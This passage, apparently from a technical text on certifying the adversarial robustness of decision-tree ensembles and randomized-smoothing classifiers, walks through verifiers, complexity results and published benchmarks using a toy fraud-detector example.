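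Andriushchenko and Hein compute exact results for boosted stumps by adding up all the stumps that split on the same column before looking for the lowest value. That leaves one step function per column. Because the columns of a box move independently, the sum of these functions' lowest values in the box is the true minimum. In the example, the combined function of the amount is 1 up to 0.40 and 0.5 above it.

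This doesn't work for deeper trees. A leaf reached only when the amount is small and the account is old depends on both columns, so the tree can't be split into a separate function for each column.

### Combinations of leaves that can occur together

An exact verifier needs a list of the combinations of leaves, one from each tree, that some row in the region reaches. There are finitely many combinations, and each has a fixed score. A combination is reachable if at least one row lies in the region and in all of its leaf boxes.

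Chen and colleagues represent this problem as a graph. Every leaf whose box overlaps the region becomes a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so they have no edges between them. With K trees, a possible combination of leaves must be a set of K nodes that are all joined to one another, called a K-clique.

Every K-clique is a possible combination, because boxes that overlap in pairs always have a row common to all of them. In each column, the interval with the largest left end, l, overlaps each of the others, so they all extend beyond l. The values just above l therefore lie in all the intervals. Because a box restricts each column separately, combining these values across columns gives a row that lies in all the boxes. The region is itself a box, so the argument covers it too. Other shapes can lack this property. For example, three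 discs can overlap in pairs without having a point in common.

The lowest score over the region is then the smallest total of any K-clique. In the two-tree example, the graph has four nodes and two edges, one between the leaves for small amounts and one between the leaves for large amounts. Their totals are 1 and 0.5, so the lowest score is 0.5. The pair that produced −1.5 is excluded because no edge joins its leaves.

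### How hard the exact problem is

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that deciding whether a tree ensemble has a counterexample is NP-complete. Most computer scientists doubt that any method can solve NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

A verifier for tree ensembles that was always fast and complete could also solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Suppose each column stands for a statement that is true if the column's value is above 0.5, and the attacker can set every column to anything from 0 to 1. Each rule of the form "A or not B or C" becomes a small tree that returns 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise. If the trees' outputs for a row add up to the number of rules, that row makes all the rules true. Deciding whether such a row exists is the satisfiability problem.

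Chen and colleagues add a more precise result. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d columns, exact verification takes a number of steps on the order of the smaller of

n^K and (2Kn)^d.

The second expression, (2Kn)^d, is useful for tables with few columns. The trees' thresholds cut each column into intervals, dividing the region into a grid of cells, and the score is constant within each cell. If the number of columns is fixed, the number of cells grows only polynomially with the size of the ensemble. With K = 100 trees of n = 32 leaves, n^K is about 10¹⁵⁰, while (2Kn)^d is about 3 × 10¹¹ for d = 3 columns. At 20 columns, (2Kn)^d is about 10⁷⁶, so neither limit helps much for an ordinary table.

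### Merging a few trees at a time

Chen and colleagues compromise between summing the worst leaves and running the full search. They divide the trees into small groups and find the possible combinations of leaves within each group. The overlap of several boxes is also a box, so each combination can be treated as a single leaf of a larger tree. Adding up the value of the worst combination in each group gives a new lower bound, and merging the groups improves it further.

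Two more trees make the steps visible. The region is the same as before, so the amount ranges from 0.36 to 0.56 and the age from 0.25 to 0.45:

| Tree | Condition | Value if true | Value otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount at most 0.40 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Amount at most 0.40 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Amount at most 0.40 | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| 4 | Age at most 0.40 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The worst leaves of the four trees, taken separately, add up to −2.4. Merging trees 1 and 2 gives a minimum of 0.5, and merging trees 3 and 4 gives −0.9, so the bound rises to −0.4. This is still inconclusive, because the first pair reaches its minimum at large amounts and the second at small ones. Merging all four trees gives the true minimum of 0.1, which proves stability.

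The verifier can stop after any level and still have a valid bound. Running every level gives the exact answer but can take exponential time.

Chen and colleagues also describe a tighter way to combine the groups, which accounts for whether neighbouring groups are compatible. On the largest model they tested, it raised the average certified distance from 0.0022 to 0.0023, but took 22 seconds per row instead of 1.3.

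### Integer programming and the first comparisons

The exact values in those tests came from Kantchelian and colleagues' method, mixed-integer linear programming. It represents the attack as linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be 0 or 1. For example, one such variable indicates whether the altered amount is at or below 0.40. The constraints keep these variables consistent, select exactly one leaf per tree, and require the total to change the class. A general-purpose solver then looks for the solution with the smallest distance, and that distance is r*.

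Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own on boosted trees. The distances and times below are averages per row for models with ordinary training, and all columns run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Trees | Exact r* | Certified distance | Time, exact | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 20 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
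| Forest cover | 80 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 355 s | 3.4 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

On HIGGS, the merging method was about 3,000 times faster than the exact method and certified roughly 79% of the exact distance. The percentage is approximate because the exact runs on HIGGS and forest cover were so slow that their averages cover only 50 rows instead of 500. The bound was nearly equal to the exact distance on breast cancer and weakest on web spam, where it reached 66%.

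A faster version of integer programming lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, so an amount can be "half" below a threshold. The speedup did not justify the weaker guarantees. The method certified only 0.064 for breast cancer and 0.00035 for HIGGS, and HIGGS still took 50 minutes per row.

For web spam, the model's weakness matters more than the bound's. Its r* of 0.00076 would be 76 cents on the fraud detector's scale. Chen and colleagues' method for training robust trees raised r* to 0.015, while accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.3%. On HIGGS, the same kind of training tripled r* to 0.0084, but accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.9%.

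### Other boxes

The clique method doesn't require every column to have the same limit, so it can handle GROOT's limits without new theory. For a different box, the verifier only has to change the first step, where it discards the leaves that no input in the box can reach.

Chen and colleagues use this freedom to find columns that can't change a prediction on their own. They let one column take any value, hold the others fixed, and check whether the prediction is stable. By this test, all three columns of the original fraud detector are unimportant at x. Changing two of them together can still clear the payment, so a list of unimportant columns can't be used to prove stability when several of them change.

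The test also works in reverse to find columns whose values alone guarantee the prediction. For x, account age and device are enough.

Regions with categorical columns are often unions of boxes, which the verifier checks one at a time. Boxes can represent the bank's $300 limit on phone payments, because the limit only lowers the maximum amount in the box for phones. They can't represent a rule such as "total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt", because it makes numeric columns depend on each other.

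### Splitting the region

Splitting the box made the interval bound work for the neural network, and it works even better for trees, because their thresholds are natural places to cut. *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) builds a verifier called Silva on this idea. (The name is Latin for "forest" and is unrelated to Silva and colleagues.) Abstract interpretation checks a computer program by running it on a simple description of many inputs, in Silva's case a box, instead of on one input at a time.

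Silva begins with the whole region. It finds the leaves within reach in each tree and computes a range for the score of each class. There are three possibilities:

- If the class of x wins throughout the box, that box needs no further work.
- If it can't win anywhere in the box, every row in the box is a counterexample.
- Otherwise, Silva splits the box along the leaves of the next tree and repeats the check on each piece.

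Once the procedure has used all the trees, each piece reaches only one leaf per tree, so its score is exact. In the two-tree example, the first check gives a lower bound of −1.5. Splitting at 0.40 leaves two pieces with scores of 1 and 0.5, which completes the proof.

Silva is sound and complete for ℓ∞ balls when each split uses a single column, because such a split cuts a box into two boxes that include no extra rows. If a tree split on the sum of two columns, the pieces would have slanted sides. For such trees, Ranzato and Zanella suggest replacing the boxes with more elaborate shapes.

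They tested Silva on Sensorless, a table with 48 numeric columns of measurements from electric motors and 11 classes. Each column could change by up to 0.01. The results for boosted trees of depth 6 are:

| Trees | Accuracy | True robust accuracy | Time for 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.0% | 29.5% | 9 s |
| 20 | 98.5% | 29.0% | 109 s |
| 25 | 98.8% | 22.6% | 836 s |
| 30 | 98.9% | 20.1% | 6,186 s |

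Doubling the number of trees multiplied the time by about 700. It raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a third of the robust rows stopped being robust. A few rows took up much of the time. With 25 trees of depth 7, Silva finished 99.79% of the rows in under 30 seconds each, but one took almost 23 minutes.

*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes VoTE, a tool that refines boxes in a similar way. VoTE goes through the trees recursively and finishes one piece before starting the next, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees. Users can replace the test it applies to each box, for instance to check safety rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance system instead of robustness.

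Ranzato and Zanella reported that Silva was 6.6 times as fast as VoTE on a boosted model of 100 trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani object that the two tools verified different models. Ranzato and Zanella had retrained the models with the same settings, and a slightly different ensemble may be much easier or harder to verify. For their own comparison, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani converted Silva's model files to VoTE's format, then converted them back to check that nothing had changed.

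### How large an ensemble can be

The number of trees is a poor predictor of whether exact verification will succeed. Integer programming took 23 seconds per row on a model with 1,000 shallow trees that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 6s, but 68 minutes per row on a HIGGS model with 300 deeper trees.

More time doesn't always help either. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, ran Silva on a random forest of 101 trees, again for 2s and 6s, with changes of up to 0.015:

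| Time limit per row | Rows without an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 434 |
| 1 minute | 190 |
| 3 minutes | 166 |
| 10 minutes | 166 |

Limited memory caused some of Silva's failures. Given ten minutes per row, it failed on 342 rows using 4 GB of memory and on 168 with 100 GB.

All these timings date from 2019 to 2023 and come from people developing their own verifiers, so they don't show what the best programs of 2026 can verify on current hardware. The annual competition for neural-network verifiers lets outsiders compare tools for networks, but not for trees. Faster tools will have raised the limits but probably not removed them, since *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* still reported steep growth in verification time in 2025.

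### Training with the proof in mind

A developer who controls training can aim for a model that is easier to certify. Andriushchenko and Hein do this in boosting by keeping, for each training row, a running total of the lowest value that each tree so far can contribute. When they add a tree, they choose its split and leaf values to reduce the error at this worst-case total. The fast verifier later computes the same total, which is why it missed so few robust rows on cod-rna after this training.

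An exact verifier can also be used in training. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, start with a population of single-leaf trees. Their program repeatedly picks two trees, replaces a branch of one with a branch of the other, and sometimes makes a random change. It is more likely to pick trees with a higher weighted sum of accuracy and stability, and it uses Silva to compute the stability. The resulting forests were on average 3.4 times as robust as ordinary random forests and 1.8% less accurate. The method needs a very large number of stability checks, but this is feasible because checking a single tree is fast.

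### Keeping the trees' thresholds apart

Calzavara and colleagues restrict the ensemble so that exact verification is always fast. Adding up each tree's worst leaf fails when the worst leaves of two trees require conflicting values of the same column. This can't happen in what they call a large-spread ensemble, because any two thresholds for the same column in different trees are more than 2ε apart.

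An attacker who can move a value by up to ε in either direction covers an interval of length 2ε. Thresholds from two different trees can't both lie in that interval, so each column can affect at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore use different columns, and under the ℓ∞ norm the attacker can carry them all out at once. If the trees vote, we only need to count the trees whose votes an attack can change. If the trees add up scores, summing the worst reachable leaf of each tree gives the exact minimum of the total score.

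The original fraud detector satisfies the condition for any ε because each of its columns appears in only one stump. The pair of trees that gave −1.5 violates it because both split at 0.40. If the second tree split at 0.65 instead, it would return +2 for every reachable amount. The sum of worst leaves would then be −1 + 2 = 1, which is correct.

Ordinary training doesn't produce such ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees in their random forests broke the rule, because the same useful thresholds recurred across trees. Their program therefore trains more trees than it needs, picks those with the fewest conflicts, and pushes the remaining thresholds apart by random amounts.

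*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to LightGBM. Once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use another too close to it. Verification over an ℓ∞ ball then takes time proportional to the number of nodes, but it remains NP-hard for the other norms.

The effect on accuracy differed between the two versions. REWEMA is a table for detecting malware, and the forests have 101 trees:

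| Model | Dataset | ε | Accuracy: ordinary, large-spread | True robust accuracy: ordinary, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | REWEMA | 0.015 | 98%, 88% | 78%, 88% |
| Forest | Web spam | 0.0006 | 94%, 85% | 81%, 82% |
| Boosted trees | Web spam | 0.0006 | 99%, 99% | 71–97%, 97% |

For the forests on web spam, the restriction lowered accuracy by nine percentage points and raised robustness by one, so its main benefit there was a faster proof. The boosted trees lost no accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues attribute this to each new tree compensating for the errors of earlier ones. It may also help that the program never moves a threshold after choosing it.

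The range of 71–97% reflects the rows on which Silva ran out of time after 10 seconds. In a separate test with ordinary and large-spread boosted models of equal size, Silva took 989 seconds for 500 web spam rows, and the new verifier took 4 seconds. Silva was faster on the handwritten digits with ε = 0.01, taking 1 second while the new verifier took 13.

Both studies used datasets with at least 254 columns and set ε to 0.03 or less in their ℓ∞ tests. Tables with fewer columns and a larger ε allow far fewer trees. If ε is 0.10, thresholds in different trees must be more than 0.20 apart, so at most five trees can use any one column. A detector with three numeric columns could then have at most 15 trees, and only if each tree used a single column. Indicator columns are more restrictive because their values are always 0 or 1, which leaves only one useful split. Under the rule for boosted trees,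 only one tree could split on whether the device is an emulator.

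## Proving stability under a shared budget

Suppose a fraudster can change the amount and the account age of the payment x by a total of 0.20, so the region is an ℓ1 ball. Flipping the amount stump takes 0.06 of this budget, and flipping the age stump takes just over 0.15. The fraudster can flip either stump but not both, which would take just over 0.21, so the score never falls below 0.5 and the detector is stable. A box verifier can't prove this, because the smallest box around the ball lets each column change by 0.20 independently, and both stumps flip somewhere in that box.

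To do better, a verifier has to work out how the attacker would divide the budget. This is easy for a linear model, because every unit of change in a given column has the same effect on the score. Suppose the score is 4 × amount − 2 × age − 0.5, which equals 0.64 at x. Under ℓ1, the attacker does best by using the whole budget on the amount, which has the larger weight, so r* = 0.64 / 4 = 0.16. Under ℓ2, the attacker does best by changing each column in proportion to its weight, so r* = 0.64 / √(4² + 2²) ≈ 0.143.

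Stumps are harder because moving a value only part of the way to a threshold achieves nothing. Imagine a row with a score of 3.5, an ℓ1 budget of 0.10 and three columns the attacker could change:

| Column | Change needed | Drop in score | Drop per 0.01 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.4 |

Flipping column A lowers the score the most per unit of budget, but it leaves only 0.04 of the budget, which is too little to flip another column, so the score stops at 0.5. Flipping B and C instead uses the whole budget and lowers the score to −0.5. A verifier based on the assumption that the attacker always starts with the largest reduction per unit of budget would wrongly certify this row.

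### Stump ensembles and the knapsack problem

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that the difficulty of verification depends on the norm and the model. A single tree is easy to verify under every norm, because the verifier can always measure the distance from the input to each leaf's box.

Stump ensembles are also easy to verify under ℓ0, since each changed column counts equally toward the budget. The verifier finds the largest drop in the score that each column can cause, sorts these drops, and subtracts the K largest from the score, where K is the number of columns the attacker may change. The three drops for the fraud detector are 3, 2 and 2, so the lowest score is 0.5 if the fraudster changes one column and −1.5 if they change two. The result is exact, and computing it takes little more time than reading the stumps and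 sorting the columns.

For ℓ1, ℓ2 and every other p strictly between 0 and infinity, complete verification of a stump ensemble is NP-complete. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which asks whether some selection of items fits within a weight limit and is worth at least a given total. Wang and colleagues turn each item into a column with one stump:

- The item's value becomes the drop in score when the stump flips.
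- Its weight becomes the distance to the threshold, raised to the power p.
- The weight limit becomes ε raised to the power p.
- The total value to reach becomes the starting score.

When a knapsack problem is encoded as a verification problem, an attack that lowers the score to zero corresponds to a set of items that fits in the knapsack and reaches the target value. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly.

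The knapsack problem is one of the milder NP-complete problems, though. When the weights are small whole numbers, dynamic programming solves it quickly by building up a table of answers to smaller problems. The method is easiest to see with the fraud detector's prices, where flipping the amount costs $30, the age $60 and the device $20. Each entry below is the lowest total that the listed stumps can give within the budget:

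| Stumps included | $20 | $30 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Amount and age | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

To fill in the last entry, the verifier compares two options. If the fraudster keeps the emulator, the device adds 1 to the −0.5 above it, for a total of 0.5. If they spend $20 on a phone, they have $30 left for the other two columns, which gives −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The second is lower, so $50 is enough to clear the payment. In general,

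D(b, j + 1) = the minimum, over every amount s from 0 to b, of D(b − s, j) + C(s, j + 1),

where D(b, j) is the lowest total from the first j columns with budget b, and C(s, j) is the lowest value that column j can contribute if the attacker spends s on it.

Distances to thresholds are rarely whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and round distances down, which favours the attacker. For the ℓ1 ball of radius 0.20 around x, steps of 0.05 are too coarse. The change of 0.06 in the amount rounds down to 0.05 and the change in age rounds down to 0.15, so both appear to fit within the fraudster's budget. With steps of 0.01, the total stays at 0.21, which exceeds the budget, and the verifier proves stability. Rounding down can therefore prevent the verifier from certifying a stable input, but it never leads to a false certificate.

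In tests on five datasets with ensembles of 20 stumps, this method came within 0.1 percentage points of the exact ℓ1 result and ran 40 to 120 times as fast as integer programming. In the exact ℓ0 results, where one column could change by any amount, the breast cancer ensemble was robust on only 4.4% of rows and the diabetes ensemble on none. Both had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks, but that training evidently gave little protection against a large change in one column.

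For deeper trees, Wang and colleagues adapt the clique method, which relied on the region being a box. For example, one leaf covers amounts up to 0.40, and a leaf from another tree covers ages above 0.50. Under ℓ1, each leaf is within 0.20 of x and the two overlap, but every row in the overlap is more than 0.21 away. The adapted method therefore measures the distance to the overlap. On ensembles of 20 trees, its ℓ1 result matched the exact one on four datasets and differed by 0.2 percentage points on the fifth.

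### The fewest columns that flip a random forest

The sorting trick for ℓ0 fails for deeper trees because the effect of changing one column can depend on the others. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) computes the exact ℓ0 answer for a random forest by turning it into a logical circuit.

The method first cuts each numeric column into intervals at the trees' thresholds, so that every column has finitely many values. For two classes, it writes each tree as a formula that is true for the rows on which the tree votes for a given class. A sorting network then combines the votes. This is a fixed arrangement of comparators, each of which outputs the larger and the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs are true or false, the larger is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", so the whole network consists of these two operations. After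 sorting, the output in the middle position is true exactly when at least half the trees voted for the class.

From this circuit, Ji and Darwiche derive a formula for each row that lists which of its current values the decision depends on. The fraud detector is simple enough to do by hand. It flags a payment exactly when at least two of its three conditions hold, so it behaves like a forest of three stumps that vote. For x, the formula is

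(amount or age) and (amount or device) and (age or device),

where each word means that the column keeps its value from x. To break an "or", the attacker has to change everything in it, so the counts on its two sides add up. To break an "and", it is enough to break the cheapest part, so the smallest count applies. Each bracket takes two changes, the minimum of the three brackets is 2, and r* under ℓ0 is 2.

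Adding the counts is valid only if the two sides of an "or" have no column in common. Ji and Darwiche guarantee this by converting the circuit into a more restricted form, which takes most of the time. Across 19 datasets, with forests of 9 to 100 trees no more than four levels deep, the conversion took from half a second to 53 minutes per class. After that, computing the count for any row takes time proportional to the length of its formula.

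The average count was below two on all 19 datasets. On a table of banknote measurements, the forest classified 96.6% of the test rows correctly, but changing a single column was enough to overturn every decision tested. A forest for recognising wines made no errors on its 27 test rows and had an average count of 1.41.

These low numbers don't rule out stability under small changes, since ℓ0 lets the attacker set a column to any value, even one they could never bring about. Ji and Darwiche also compute all the smallest sets of changes that overturn a decision. A bank could check whether a fraudster controls every column changed in at least one of these sets.

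### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids searching for the best split, but it requires changing the classifier. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f returns most often on randomly perturbed copies of the row. The standard version adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each numeric column.

Let p be the probability that f assigns class y to a noisy copy of x. Horváth and colleagues build on a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter. If p is above 0.5, then g(x + δ) = y for every change δ with an ℓ2 size below

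R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a cutoff must be for a normally distributed value to fall below it with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1.28 for p = 0.9 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The formula follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. If the attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud moves with it, and some copies may cross into a region where f returns another class. The worst possible f, given p, has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with class y everywhere on the near side. That boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. When x has moved r towards it, the share of copies still in class y is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half at r = R. Since the Gaussian cloud has the same shape in every direction, only the length of δ matters, however the attacker divides the change among the columns.

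This theorem uses an average over random noise to guarantee robustness against deliberate attacks. In the earlier test, the fraud detector flagged 99% of randomly disturbed payments, but a fraudster who knew the thresholds could still get past it. For the smoothed detector, a similar percentage does guarantee protection, because its answer depends on all the noisy copies of a payment, and no small change to the payment can affect enough of them to change that answer.

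Other kinds of noise suit other norms. Uniform noise between −λ and λ in each column gives an ℓ1 radius of 2λ(p − 0.5). Smoothing works poorly for ℓ∞ on wide tables, because an ℓ2 ball of radius R in d columns contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius only R/√d, which for 100 columns is a tenth of R. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that changing the noise distribution essentially doesn't improve how the radius depends on d. For any ℓq norm with q above 2, the largest radius smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/q).

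### Sampling and its error

For most classifiers nobody can compute the probability p exactly, so the verifier estimates it. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) draw 100,000 noisy copies of each row when f is a neural network. They count how many f assigns to class y and use the count to calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Since R grows with p, this bound gives a valid but smaller radius.

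With fewer samples, the loss of radius can be large. If 982 out of 1,000 noisy copies get class y, the lower bound on p is about 0.965. For σ = 0.1, that gives a radius of 0.18, whereas knowing that p is exactly 0.982 would give 0.21. Even when all the copies agree, the certified radius can't exceed about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies or about 3.8σ with 100,000. Horváth and colleagues point out that the number of samples has to grow exponentially to raise this maximum.

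Unlike the verifiers for trees, this verifier is sound only with high probability. At 99.9% confidence, as many as 10 out of 10,000 certificates could rest on an overestimate of p. If the verifier has too few samples to establish that p is above 0.5, it returns no class.

### Noise for categorical columns

Gaussian noise isn't meaningful for a categorical column such as device type, so Lee and colleagues let each column keep its value with probability α and otherwise switch to one of its other values at random. Their certificate is an ℓ0 radius, the number of columns an attacker can change without altering the smoothed prediction.

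As with Gaussian noise, the proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p. Lee and colleagues sort all possible noisy rows by how much more likely each is to come from x than from the altered row. The worst classifier assigns class y first to the rows where this ratio is highest, because they add least to the probability of y after the attacker alters x.

The fraud detector works as an example if each column records only whether its stump's condition holds. All three conditions hold for x. With α = 0.8, the probability that at least two still hold in a noisy copy is p = 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

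Now suppose the attacker changes one column. A noisy copy shows that column's original value with probability 0.8 if it comes from x, but only 0.2 if it comes from the altered row. The worst classifier puts all of these copies in class y, which accounts for 0.8 of p. The remaining 0.096 has to come from copies with the other value, and these are four times as likely under the altered row. The altered row therefore gets class y with a probability of at least

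0.2 + 4 × 0.096 = 0.584.

This is above 0.5, so the smoothed detector is stable against any change to one column. Certifying two changes would require p above 0.969.

The actual probability after one change is 0.704. The bound is lower because it must hold for every classifier with the same p. Lee and colleagues compared their certificates with an exhaustive search on black-and-white images of digits. For one changed pixel, the certified accuracy was 92.1%, close to the exact 95.4%, but for two it was 77.4%, compared with an exact 92.6%.

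Lee and colleagues use the model's structure to compute both p and the worst attack exactly for a decision tree that uses each binary column at most once. They tried this on a table of molecules with 1,024 columns, each recording whether a particular chemical substructure is present. The general bound on the predicted probability was far off, by an average of 0.358 for one change and 0.402 for two.

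### Exact smoothing for stump ensembles

Horváth and colleagues remove the sampling for stump ensembles. As in Andriushchenko and Hein's method, they first combine the stumps into one step function per column. The noise is independent across columns, so the outputs of these functions are too. The probability of each output is the probability that the noisy value falls between two thresholds, which a program can compute from the normal distribution.

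Dynamic programming then combines the columns one at a time. It keeps a table of possible totals and their probabilities, and adds each of a new column's possible outputs to every total so far. To stop the table from growing exponentially, Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values to a grid, typically of 100 values. They smooth and certify the rounded model, so the results are still exact for that model.

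Categorical columns get no noise. Instead, the verifier finds the most damaging change in each one, sums the damage from the r0 worst changes, and shifts the whole distribution by that total. This gives a joint certificate for an ℓ2 change in the numeric columns and up to r0 category changes.

For the fraud detector with σ = 0.1, the noisy amount stays above 0.40 with probability Φ(0.6) = 0.726, and the noisy age stays at or below 0.50 with probability Φ(1.5) = 0.933. Multiplying the probabilities gives the distribution of the score:

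| Amount stump | Age stump | Probability | Score with emulator | Score with phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.677 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Unchanged | Flipped | 0.048 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Flipped | Unchanged | 0.256 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Flipped | Flipped | 0.018 | −1.5 | −3.5 |

With the device fixed at emulator, the detector flags every case except the last, so p = 0.982 and R = 0.1 × 2.09 = 0.209. Changing the device to a phone lowers every score by 2. The detector then flags only the first case, so p = 0.677 and R = 0.046. The smoothed detector therefore still flags x after any change of device combined with numeric changes of ℓ2 size below 0.046.

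### The certificate belongs to the smoothed detector

With the device fixed, the original detector's ℓ2 value of r* is 0.162, so a certified radius of 0.209 would be too large for it. The row (0.40, 0.51, emulator) lies 0.171 from x, and the original detector clears it. The smoothed detector flags it, because the original flags 73% of the row's noisy copies. A bank that smooths its detector to get a certificate but keeps using the original gets no guarantee from that certificate.

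The two detectors also disagree on rows that nobody has altered. The original flags a $405 payment from a phone and a 350-day-old account. The smoothed version clears it, since the amount is so close to the threshold that only 49% of the noisy copies get flagged. Smoothing can therefore reduce accuracy, and the choice of σ affects both accuracy and the radius:

| | R with the device fixed | R with one change of device |
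|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.05 | 0.180 | 0.060 |
| σ = 0.1 | 0.209 | 0.046 |
| σ = 0.2 | 0.272 | None: the smoothed detector clears the payment |
| Original detector's r* | 0.162 | 0.06 |

More noise makes the smoothed detector rely less on the amount and the age, which increases the radius when the device is fixed. The detector then relies more on the device, so an attacker can fool it more easily by changing the device.

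Even for the smoothed detector, the certified radius is only a lower bound on r*. Horváth and colleagues compute p exactly, but the formula that converts p into a radius is still based on the worst classifier with that p. At σ = 0.1, the smoothed detector's true r* is about 0.231 with the device fixed and 0.050 with one change of device.

The original classifier must also be accurate on noisy inputs. Horváth and colleagues smoothed stumps for the breast cancer data with σ = 1. The smoothed model's accuracy was 26.3% when they trained the stumps on clean data in the usual way, and 100% when they chose the splits and leaf values to suit the noise. To choose them, they counted each row on both sides of a split, weighted by the probability that its noisy copy would land on each side.

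### Joint certificates on census and credit data

With this training, Horváth and colleagues certified 82.5% of the breast cancer test rows at an ℓ2 radius of 0.7, compared with 60.6% for Wang and colleagues. The two results come from different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the proof technique alone. The gain from avoiding sampling is clearer. On images of the digits 1 and 5, exact smoothing increased the average certified radius by 33% over sampling with 100,000 copies and took less than a thousandth of a second per image.

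For joint certificates, Horváth and colleagues used Adult, a census table for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000, and a table of credit applicants. They report balanced certified accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. These are their results from 2022:

| Changes of category allowed | Adult, ℓ2 radius 0 | Adult, 0.5 | Adult, 1.0 | Credit, 0 | Credit, 0.5 | Credit, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
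| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 74.1% | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 52.7% | 41.7% | 37.1% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 13.6% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

On Adult, allowing one change of category lowers certified accuracy about as much as allowing a numeric change of 0.5. On the credit data, it lowers certified accuracy much more. The models use eight categorical columns for Adult and seven for credit, so an attacker who can change three of them controls a large part of the row.

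A classifier that puts everyone in the same class has a balanced certified accuracy of 50% for any region. Most entries in the table are below that. They come from models that do put people in different classes, but they show how little a certificate covers once several categories can change.

Leaving out the categorical columns is not a good solution. On Adult, a model that used only the numeric columns scored 74.9% on unchanged inputs and 42.4% at a radius of 0.5. The full model did better at that radius even when the attacker could also change one category, but not when the attacker could change two.

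Exact smoothing doesn't extend to general ensembles of deeper trees, because trees that share columns no longer have independent outputs. Horváth and colleagues consider this of little practical relevance, since deeper ensembles gave worse ℓp results in earlier work. But the limitation still affects an organisation that already relies on a boosted ensemble of deep trees. It can smooth its model by sampling instead, which takes more computation and introduces a probability of error.

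### Intrusion detectors

Records of network traffic have columns with very different meanings, so adding the same noise to all of them is a crude choice. The theorem allows a separate σᵢ for each column. Dividing each column by its σᵢ turns the noise back into the standard kind, and the certificate then covers every change for which

√(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

For the fraud detector with the device fixed, setting σ to 0.05 for the amount and 0.1 for the age gives p = 0.992. The amount alone can then change by almost 0.121, or the age alone by almost 0.242.

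*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise only to the columns that an attacker can change. In the fraud detector example, suppose the payment comes from a phone and the fraudster can change only the amount. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to both numeric columns gives a radius of 0.046. Adding it only to the amount raises p to 0.726 and the radius to 0.06, which equals the original detector's r*. But the guarantee then no longer covers the account age, so it fails if the fraudster can buy an older account.

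*MARS* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) certifies neural networks that detect intrusions. Huang (2025) explains in *Research on Key Techniques for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that the method uses both the smoothed classifier's output and its gradient. Two classifiers can have the same p at x but different gradients, so knowing the gradient rules out some of the worst cases that the standard formula must allow for. Huang reports larger certified regions than with existing methods on several detectors and datasets.

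MARS also calculates a separate radius for each column, based on how sensitive the prediction is to it. This is useful for traffic data, where a single radius can't describe both a packet count and a duration. But anyone using these radii needs to know whether they still hold when several columns change at once. In the fraud example, 0.121 and 0.242 are the limits for changing one column at a time. A fraudster who changed both columns by these amounts would send a $339 payment from a 592-day-old account, and the smoothed detector would clear it.

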